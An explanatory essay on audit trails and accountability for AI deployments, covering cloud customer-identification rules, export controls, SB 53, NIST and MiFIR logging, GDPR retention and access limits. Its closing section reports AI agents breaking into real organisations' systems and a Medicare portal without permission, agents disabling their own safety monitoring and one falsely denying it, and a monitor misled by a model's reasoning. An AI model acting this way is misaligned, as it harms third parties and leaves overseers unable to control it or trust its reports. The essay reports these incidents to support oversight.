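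Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give providers a wider role that includes deployment. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut them off. Record keeping is the easiest of these, because providers already collect much of the information for billing and maintenance:

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? | Nearest part of the bank's trail |
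|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, network addresses | Yes | Much of it | Requester |
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes | Hardly, if at all | Request and allocation |
| Power use, network traffic and chip activity | Often | Partly, by changing how the software runs, probably at a cost in speed | Consumption |
| Code and data | No | Not applicable | What the assistant tells customers |

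The evidence is therefore strongest for the hardware and weakest for the person. For intent, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers with very large workloads to declare what they will run, then check the declarations with software that classifies work by its patterns of chip and network activity. Classifiers trained on a set of more than 3,000 jobs reached 95% accuracy in telling ten model designs apart. But researchers mostly ran the jobs in such studies themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if a mistake can lead to a false report to a regulator.

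Even a perfect classifier of this kind could confirm only that the bank was running a model and not training one.

### The US customer-identification rule

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have made customer identification compulsory. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it had no threshold for identification and applied only to foreign customers of US companies that rent out computing infrastructure.

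Each provider would have needed a written programme to check whether a customer's owners were US persons, and to collect and verify the details of foreign ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) lists the customer's name and address among those details. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, according to the National Law Review. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. A foreign bank that only wanted to run a mortgage assistant would have had to identify itself but not explain the deployment.

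The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* has not taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not finalised, although its copy of the text dates from March 2025. More recently, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, which appeared in Issues in Science and Technology after a House vote in January 2026, still calls for a KYC regime to fill the gap. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two presidential orders behind the proposal, in January 2025.

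Export controls have moved faster, with the House passing the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, did not treat cloud services as exports at the time. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access.

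In November BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip exports (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

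A data centre operator can hardly comply with the new licence requirement without finding out where its large customers and their parent companies are based. US export rules also generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. But the licence requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, so a provider could meet it without knowing which team had asked for a model, or why.

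### What AI companies can already trace

Many organisations send questions to a model that an AI company or cloud company runs for them, instead of renting GPUs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to govern AI at this stage. Under one of them, "authenticated account identity and request tracing", a platform would verify each customer's identity, keep logs that link requests to customers, and let regulators or auditors see the logs under documented procedures.

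Ansari rates this as *currently deployable*, the highest of four readiness levels. The rating means that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially, not that the whole mechanism is ready for regulators. Ansari also describes it as "not full regulatory KYC".

The evidence comes from the documentation of four vendors:

- Amazon's Bedrock service identifies customers through Amazon's access-management system and records activity in its audit log.
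- Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in certain circumstances.
- OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default and gives customers' administrators access to audit logs.
- Google always logs administrative activity, but customers have to switch on the logs of who accessed data.

Retention periods for these logs vary by vendor and contract. Most of the features are for the vendor's own monitoring or for customers' administrators, so they are better evidence that a platform can trace an account than that a regulator could follow a request. If the bank's mortgage assistant used one of these services, only the bank could connect the assistant's account or key to employee-417.

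According to the paper, the mechanism is adequate against users and deployers with few resources, partly effective against those with moderate resources, and inadequate against those with the resources of a state. A state-level deployer can run the model on its own machines, which the platform's logs don't cover.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave the same rating for five. That agreement is reasonable, but the sample is small. The main conclusion still seems sound, because a platform cannot log activity that happens elsewhere.

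### Frontier-model laws and internal use

Ansari also finds that the EU, US and UK regimes based on training computation attach no duties to the computation used to run a model afterwards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also uses a training threshold, but it addresses how developers use their own models. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

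SB 53 defines *deploying* a model as making it available to a third party. Before deploying a new model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Like a model card, the report covers the model as a whole rather than each customer's purpose.

Under the law, internal use means that only a company's own staff use a model. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks.

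Suppose a researcher at such a company gives an unreleased model 5,000 GPUs for a month to run experiments. The company is required to have described how it handles such risks, but SB 53 does not require it to record the researcher's name, the purpose or the number of GPUs. The law's five-year retention period applies to information a developer redacts from its published documents, not to deployment logs.

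Such a log could still matter, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow the developer's own framework. If the framework requires a review before extensive internal use, a dated approval linked to the allocation would be the obvious evidence that the review came first.

### General security logging in China and the United States

China's Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators, which include network owners, network managers and companies that provide services over networks. They must monitor and record network operations and security incidents, and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The EU AI Act sets the same minimum period for logs.

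The duty is useful mainly because it covers many organisations, whatever software they run. If the bank had a platform in China, its logs might show when a program connected to the machine that served the assistant. The rule does not require logs to record a purpose or an approval, so a log could comply without explaining the deployment.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, and many private organisations use it voluntarily. Its controls on auditing have the prefix AU. AU-2 tells an organisation to decide which events to log, and AU-3 sets out what each record must establish:

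- what type of event occurred
- when and where it occurred
- its source and its outcome
- the identity of any people, programs or objects associated with it

These fields are close to those in the 1987 guide for trusted systems, and they still omit the requester's purpose. AU-10 requires evidence that a person or program took a particular action, so that the action cannot credibly be denied. AU-11 requires organisations to retain audit records but lets each one choose how long to keep them.

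CM-3, a control outside the AU group, resembles the bank's approval more closely than the AU controls do. It requires an organisation to review proposed changes to a system's configuration, approve or reject them, document the decisions and keep records of the changes. If the bank treated every deployment as a controlled change, CM-3 would cover both AP-318 and the unapproved increase to 20% of customers. It does not specifically mention GPUs or running time, so the bank would have to add them to its change records.

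### Financial order records

EU financial law goes further by requiring records that link the people and programs behind a request to what they received. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), investment firms and trading venues, such as stock exchanges, must keep order data for at least five years. Delegated Regulation 2017/580, which took effect in January 2018, lists the fields that venues must record.

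Imagine an investment firm that manages a pension fund's money. One of its portfolio managers decides to buy 1,000 shares, a trading algorithm sends the order to an exchange, and the exchange can fill only 400. The main fields translate quite easily to the bank's deployment request:

| Field in the exchange's record | Share order | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The pension fund | The mortgage team |
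| Person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision | The portfolio manager | employee-417 |
| Person or algorithm responsible for execution | The trading algorithm | mortgage-agent |
| Order identifier | The exchange's code for the order | DR-2041 |
| Event | New, changed, cancelled, rejected, or partly or fully executed | Submission, change, withdrawal, refusal or grant |
| Initial and traded quantity | 1,000 and 400 shares | Eight and four GPUs |
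| Transaction identifier | The exchange's code for the trade | GR-877 |

Separate fields for decision and execution would solve the bank's problem with ordinary logs, where the agent's name can replace the employee's. The record also shows the difference between what the firm wanted and what it got, and MiFIR requires data that link an order to the resulting trades.

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which covers reports of completed trades, requires a firm to give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use it consistently and never assign it to another algorithm. If several people make a decision together, the firm uses criteria set beforehand to choose the one with primary responsibility. The bank could apply both rules to its agents and approvers.

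But each field accepts either a person or an algorithm. If an algorithm decides to buy the shares, the order record can be complete without naming a human, so copying this design would not help with agents that act by themselves.

The order record also has no field for why the pension fund should own the shares, though it includes the price and quantity that the firm wanted. This matters less for shares, since a regulator can often judge an order by its effect on the market, but a deployment record still needs the stated intent.

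A third difference is that orders usually pass between separate companies. The investment firm and the exchange each keep records, which a regulator can compare. A bank that runs its own platform is on both sides of the transaction, so it has to rely on having its records held separately.

Delegated Regulation 2017/589, part of the same body of law, requires a person designated by a firm's senior management to authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also be able to establish when each material change to the software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The mortgage assistant is not a trading algorithm, but a similar rule for AI deployments would have required a name in the approval line of CH-12, where the bank's auditor found none. Financial firms have worked under these requirements since 2018, which is fairly good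 evidence that recording approvals for software changes is practical.

### Do such rules burden the wrong people?

Customer identification appears to have two weaknesses. It collects information about many people who have done nothing wrong. It also misses anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model and runs it on their own computer, which is possible because the developer has published the file of numbers that makes the model work.

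The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, made the first objection to the US proposal, which is that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking, so it would probably have to collect and keep information about every customer, including Americans. Such checks can become expensive. Egan and Heim themselves cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022.

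The Department of Commerce expected much lower costs. It estimated that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39 in staff time, and that each provider would have between 100 and 1,000 affected accounts a year. Across the industry, these checks would cost between $78,000 and $72 million a year. The wide range comes mostly from uncertainty about whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837.

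If the i2Coalition is right, the number of accounts is the least reliable part of this estimate. A single provider with a million new accounts a year would spend $39 million at the same rate, over half the department's upper figure for the whole industry. Automation would reduce the cost per account, but the provider would still hold identity data on a million customers.

Researchers who favour identification reply that it should apply only to very large customers. Heim and colleagues note that these customers are few and are companies, not private individuals, and that providers can measure their use from billing data without reading their code. This answers the complaint about burden well, but it helps less against deliberate evasion, since a customer could split a large project between several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, but acknowledge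 that US competition law may restrict such sharing.

A high threshold also makes the second weakness worse. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models, including some that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They would leave those models to other safeguards. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about open-weight models run on consumer machines, where no platform exists to keep a log. Ansari's fallback is to govern the chips, which would be a much larger undertaking than checking customers' names.

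The gap is serious for a government trying to find people who are hiding, but it matters less for organisations that aren't hiding. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own GPUs, no provider could identify the requester, but the bank could still record the request, the approval and the grant, and a financial regulator could require it to. For ordinary deployments, a duty on the organisation using the model would therefore cover more cases than a duty on computing providers, and it would not require cloud companies to collect identity documents.

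### The rules compared

| Rule or proposal | Requester's identity | Stated intent | Grant | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim (proposal) | Company, key staff and owners | High-level purpose | Whether the provider supplied or refused the computing power | None listed |
| Heim and colleagues (proposal) | Customer | Declarations for very large workloads | Hardware and hours | Left to legislation |
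| US customer-identification rule (proposed in 2024, not final) | Foreign customers and their owners | No | No | Two years after the account's closure or last use |
| US remote-access rule (in force since November 2026) | In practice, headquarters and ultimate parent | No | Only whether the computing power is "significant" | Generally five years, under export rules |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Intended uses of the model, not of each deployment | No | Five years, for redacted information only |
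| China's Cybersecurity Law (in force) | Not specified for logs | No | No | At least six months |
| NIST SP 800-53 (for US federal systems) | People and programs associated with each logged event | No | Decisions on configuration changes, but not specifically hardware | Each organisation decides |
| EU financial order records (in force) | Client, and the person or algorithm responsible | Terms of the order, but not the reason | Quantity traded, linked to the order | At least five years |

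## How much should be recorded, and who may see it?

Data protection law limits what a bank can keep and for how long, even though someone investigating a mortgage complaint would like it to have kept every name, reason and conversation for as long as the customer has the loan. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". An organisation may hold only the data it needs for those purposes, and must erase or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them.

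The French data protection authority, CNIL (2021), recommends keeping logs for six months to a year. It considers this long enough in most cases to identify security breaches, and warns that attackers could target a larger store or someone could misuse it for another purpose. According to IAPP's *CNIL releases draft recommendation on retention of traceability data*, the draft made an exception where the law requires longer retention.

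CNIL had security logs in mind, whereas a deployment trail is meant to show who decided what, which may matter for years. The bank could therefore justify keeping its request (DR-2041) and approval (AP-318) for longer, but it would have to choose a period and explain it. The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) also requires the bank to tell employees how long it will keep their data, or how it will decide the period.

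### Employees' names and reasons

The request and approval contain personal data about employees, though nothing about individual customers. They show that employee-417 asked for eight GPUs and that employee-102 thought a smaller pilot was enough. Personal data can include opinions and assessments, so AP-318 may be personal data about both employees.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar record in *Pankki S* (2023). J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank said it had been checking whether J.M. was the same person as a debtor with his surname, which could have been a conflict of interest. It refused to name the employees.

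The court held that J.M. had a right to the dates and purposes, but not normally to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. He could get the names only if they were essential for exercising his rights, and even then the employees' rights would have to be considered. If he doubted the bank's explanation, he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information.

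If the mortgage assistant looked up a customer's data, that customer could therefore learn when and why. They probably could not use the GDPR to obtain DR-2041, because it does not relate to any particular customer. The court did not decide what happens when an employee acts outside instructions, because J.M. had not claimed that any employee did so.

Employee-417 might also ask the bank to delete CH-12, the record of the unapproved increase to 20% of customers. If the bank keeps the trail on the basis of its legitimate interests, employee-417 can object. The bank can refuse if it has compelling grounds or needs the record for legal claims. It could probably refuse while an investigation is open, but probably not twenty years later.

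At that point the bank has to delete the personal data, even from a hash chain, where removing a record breaks the chain. Blockchains have the same problem, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, issued final guidelines on them in July. EDPB (2026) rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. If a record contains a mistake, the EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct it, but in other cases the bank would have to erase the error.

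These rules may change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed their position on amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would keep the definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonyms. They still have to negotiate the final text. *Digitaler Omnibus*, from netzpolitik.org, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the European Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

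### Pseudonyms, hashes and destroyed keys

The bank can design its trail so that personal content can disappear while the chain stays intact.

"Employee-417" is already a pseudonym. A separate table links it to a real name, and the bank can put a different team in charge of that table. An auditor can then follow the request and ask for the name only if necessary. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the row from the table.

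Until then, the record is personal data for the bank, but it may not be for an outsider without the table. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026), in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, cite a September 2025 judgment that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation follow this approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it.

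Pseudonyms fail when other details in the record identify the person. If only one member of the mortgage team works on AI, any colleague can identify employee-417 from the team and the date, even after the bank has deleted the table linking pseudonyms to names. A fixed pseudonym also links all of a person's requests, so identifying them once exposes the rest. A new pseudonym for each request would prevent this, but an auditor would then need the table to see that the same person had made three refused requests.

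Another design keeps sensitive text in an ordinary database and puts only its hash in the trail. An auditor with the text can check it against the hash, and the bank can delete the text later. For records of a model's use, Ojewale and colleagues similarly suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access controls.

A plain hash does not protect text that somebody can guess. If the bank hashed its purpose codes, a curious colleague could hash all four options, from "customer pilot" to "urgent fix", and see which one matched. Six-digit staff numbers have only a million possibilities, which a laptop can try in about a second. The usual remedy is a *salt*, a long random value that the bank joins to the text before hashing:

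H(salt ‖ "urgent fix")

The bank has to keep the salt secret and outside the trail, because anyone who has it can guess the text as before. The EDPB says that once the bank deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the text, provided the salt never leaked and the hash function is still secure. The bank also has to delete the text itself from every backup.

The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which can hide text more completely. In one well-known type, the Pedersen commitment, the trail would store

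C = gᵐhʳ

where m is the text converted to a number, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public values in a suitable mathematical group. Every other possible text has some r that gives the same C. After the bank deletes m and r, C therefore reveals nothing about the text, however much computing power somebody has. The drawback is that anyone who could calculate the exponent linking g and h could pass off a different text as the original. No practical way to do this is publicly known if the bank chooses the values properly.

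Alternatively, the bank could encrypt the personal content, store the encrypted version in the trail, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This fails if a copy of the key survives, or if somebody later breaks the encryption. The EDPB warns that even the best encryption will become outdated if the data stays in place indefinitely. Each record also needs its own key, because with a single key for the whole trail, the bank could not erase employee-417's data without losing everyone else's.

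All of these designs make it possible to destroy evidence early. If somebody deleted the reason in AP-318 before an investigation, the hash would show that a reason had existed but not what it was. The power to delete should therefore belong to someone who neither requests nor approves deployments.

The legal effect of these designs is also uncertain. The EDPB recommends keyed hashes and commitments as proof that data existed, but later advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in hashed or encrypted form. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the lack of detail in the guidelines on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

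Unlike most users of a public blockchain, the bank controls its own log, so it could start a new chain every year and delete each chain whole when its retention period ends. Only the salted hashes it had sent to an outside transparency service would remain. If a complaint were still open, the bank could export the relevant records with their proofs before deleting the chain.

### How long providers keep request records

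If the assistant runs on an AI company's service, the provider may have records that the bank did not keep. Ansari collected providers' default retention periods from their documents in May 2026. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. Google's Vertex AI has a standard retention period of 90 days, or 60 days for designated models, including some of Anthropic's.

For a record from 16 March, when employee-417 raised the share of customers, the periods would end as follows:

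| Rule or default | Period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | 30 days | 15 April |
| Vertex AI, designated models | 60 days | 15 May |
| Vertex AI, standard | 90 days | 14 June |
| CNIL's recommendation for logs | Six months to a year | 16 September to 16 March |
| EU anti-money-laundering rules, for customer identity and transactions | At least five years after the customer relationship ends | Depends on when the customer leaves |

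A complaint in November would come after all three provider retention periods had ended, and too late for a log that the bank kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum. J.M. requested his information about four and a half years after the events, though he had known about the look-ups since 2014. One case cannot show how long complaints usually take. The customer in Ojewale and colleagues' hypothetical case also complains months after the bank deploys the assistant, which is plausible for a product as slow-moving as a mortgage.

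Customers can further reduce what the provider records. OpenAI can approve a customer for logs that exclude content, and it also offers zero data retention. A bank might choose zero retention to protect its customers' privacy, but it would then have to keep any evidence itself.

Other records, such as Google's logs of who accessed data and the Kubernetes audit log, exist only if somebody switches them on. Vertex AI can write requests and responses to a customer's own database, but for other companies' models it does this only if the customer uses a regional endpoint. The bank should check these settings before the pilot starts, because it cannot create the missing records afterwards.

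A sensible compromise is to restrict access in stages. Université Toulouse Capitole (2023) keeps its computer logs for at most a year, and after three months uses them only in anonymised form or in response to an official demand. The bank could do the same with customers' conversations, but keep the request, approval and grant for several years. It should also suspend deletion for any deployment under investigation. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to keep data about them that it no longer needs, if they need it for a legal claim.

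### What the records cost to store

Request records take up very little space. Suppose the pilot produces ten of them, at 2 kilobytes (KB) each, and customers have 10,000 conversations a day for 14 days. At ten questions per conversation, that makes 1.4 million questions. For each question, the model receives and writes 16 KB of text, including its instructions, product information and the earlier conversation. The question and answer make up 1 KB of that.

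| What the bank keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Request, approval, grant and changes | 10 × 2 KB | 20 KB |
| Questions and answers | 1.4 million × 1 KB | 1.4 GB |
| Everything the model received and wrote | 1.4 million × 16 KB | 22.4 GB |

The full conversations are about a million times larger than the request records, but storing them is still affordable. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, 22.4 GB would cost about 45 cents a month. If the assistant served every customer for a year, the bank would have 11.7 terabytes, which would cost about $230 a month to store. A searchable log service could cost many times more.

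Staff time and risk are larger problems. At three minutes per conversation, an employee would need 7,000 hours to read all 140,000. The conversations may also contain customers' incomes, debts and family circumstances, so leaking them would do far more harm than leaking ten request records.

Keeping only a random sample would reduce both costs, but it would rarely help with an individual complaint, because a sample of 200 would have a 0.14% chance of including any given conversation. The bank could instead keep every question and answer for a limited time, then keep only the sample and any conversations under dispute. If the trail records which instructions and product information were in use, the bank does not need to store another copy of them with every question.

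### Who may read the trail

CNIL recommends giving people access to logs only through specific authorisations based on strict necessity. For the bank, this could mean:

| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Requester | Their own requests, the decisions and the reasons |
| Approver | Requests awaiting their decision, and earlier refusals for the same deployment |
| Platform operator | Approved limits and grants |
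| Internal auditor | All records under pseudonyms, and real names for a documented case |
| Regulator | The records it has legal power to demand, with names if needed |

Permission to search should be narrower than permission to read. An auditor who looks up DR-2041 sees one decision, but a manager who searches for everything by employee-417 could use the trail to judge that person's performance. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers. The bank could allow searches by request number but require a case number and a second person's agreement for searches by name. Exports need similar limits, since the bank cannot easily control or delete a file that has left the system.

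The bank should log searches and views as well as exports. These entries are personal data about the readers, as the log in *Pankki S* was, and they need their own retention period. Someone other than the trail's administrators should review them, because an administrator could otherwise look up a colleague unnoticed.

Trade secrets are another reason to limit access. The bank's requests may reveal unannounced products, and the developer of its base model may not want to disclose its training data. The GDPR protects trade secrets when somebody requests their own data, but does not let an organisation use them as a reason to withhold everything.

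Companies can keep such material private from each other by using the signed pointers that Ojewale and colleagues propose. A pointer to an evaluation record could contain the address of the developer's log, the record's identifier, the model version and a brief statement that the evaluation was complete.

A pointer cannot show whether the evaluation was any good, and it becomes useless if the developer deletes the record it points to. The bank's contract should therefore require the developer to keep the record for as long as the bank keeps DR-2041, and to let an independent auditor read it. A hash in the pointer can also disclose more than the developer intended. If it is the hash of an open-weight model, anyone with a copy of that model can find out what the developer's product is built on.

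## Do these records make anyone accountable?

A trail can be complete, unaltered and open to the right readers without making anyone accountable. At the bank, CH-12 shows that employee-417 raised the mortgage assistant's share of customers from 5% to 20%. Somebody still has to read the entry and question both employee-417 and whoever let the traffic settings be changed this way. That person also needs the power to act if the answers are poor, for instance by ending the pilot or fining the bank.

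No published case appears to test a deployment-request trail in this way. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. Most of these agents were being tested or used internally, not serving customers, but investigators had much the same questions as the bank's auditor: what somebody had asked for, what access the agent actually had, and who found out.

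### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's network. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other. The models entered the systems of three real organisations, and in the worst case reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

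In a deployment trail, this would be a mismatch between the network access somebody approved and the access granted. Comparing the two could have exposed it before the first test, without anyone reading a model's output. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

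Anthropic already had logs of the three incidents, the earliest from April, but it did not begin its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day Anthropic had found all three among 141,006 test runs, and it notified those affected on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the time of the report had noticed anything.

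The quick search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, Anthropic explained in a longer assessment in September. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

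Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the evidence. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had explained away considerable contrary evidence and pursued their task recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied only on a model's own statements to make strong claims about its beliefs. The transcripts of those three incidents had not changed, so an outsider with only the July summary would have had an account that looked complete but reached a conclusion Anthropic no longer holds.

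### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, somebody at OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency on 19 June, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Nobody had given it permission. OpenAI later told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information.

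OpenAI reconstructed the breach from a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the message about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

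| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By the September assessment |
| Three other Claude incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

A better log might have shortened the time between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it, which was at most 54 days. It would not have shortened the next period of at least 29 days, when OpenAI had the record but the agency did not know about the breach.

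The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls OpenAI's later engagement constructive but finds both the timeliness and the method of the company's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures for malicious cyberattacks were not designed to identify an incident of this kind.

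Much of the detailed timeline is public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. A senator would find it much harder to obtain an American company's internal logs.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents evidently had enough access to change the controls on their own work. One agent then falsely denied having changed them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

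OpenAI must have had evidence other than the agent's word to know that the denial was false. This is a practical reason to keep logs in separate custody, and it applies to the bank too. If mortgage-agent could edit the platform's monitoring settings, an auditor could not treat a month with no recorded incidents as a sign that nothing had happened. The grant should list access to monitoring as a separate permission that is normally refused.

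Two weeks earlier, METR had argued that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should treat the tools they use to observe them as security-critical infrastructure. Its list of publications also describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

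Monitoring software can also draw the wrong conclusion from an intact log. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught its incidents. They missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, so the problem seems to be how much weight a monitor gives to a model's explanation of itself. The bank's auditor should likewise be careful about relying on a purpose that an agent wrote.

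### Who can ask questions, and with what effect?

The argument for stronger oversight is that records produce accountability only if someone independent can obtain them, question the people responsible, and impose a consequence. If outsiders cannot obtain the records, the company decides what they learn. If they cannot question anyone, they learn only what was written down, and if they cannot impose a consequence, the company can give a bad answer and continue as before.

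Even inside a company, an alert achieves little if nobody acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the breach. OpenAI acknowledged in its own technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Another OpenAI incident became public because outsiders had a record that the company did not control. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting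 such behaviour. No US law required it to disclose the episode, although the EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents might have, Fortune (2026) noted.

METR set out a more regular arrangement in July. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* outlines the questions that an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how the investigators should share their findings. People sometimes confuse this with METR's October post, which is about protecting observation tools rather than about outsiders' access to them.

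Anthropic's agreement with METR puts much of the idea into practice. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and interview employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The interviews matter because transcripts alone might not explain why two companies had different ideas about internet access. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR's list of publications, whose latest entry dates from 5 November, does not yet include any findings.

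In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Even full access would not be enough, since evaluators still have to turn it into useful results, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

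These arrangements meet the first two conditions, at least while the companies want them to. An assessor can publish an embarrassing report, but it can't fine a company or order it to stop a test.

The European Commission could impose a fine under the AI Act. In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. It has not yet opened them or made a finding against either company. A dispute over the Act's research exemption could decide whether the Commission can go further.

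An Australian review called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Accepting them does not itself make reporting mandatory, because the government has only agreed to consider it.

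So far, the visible consequences in Australia have been political. The prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

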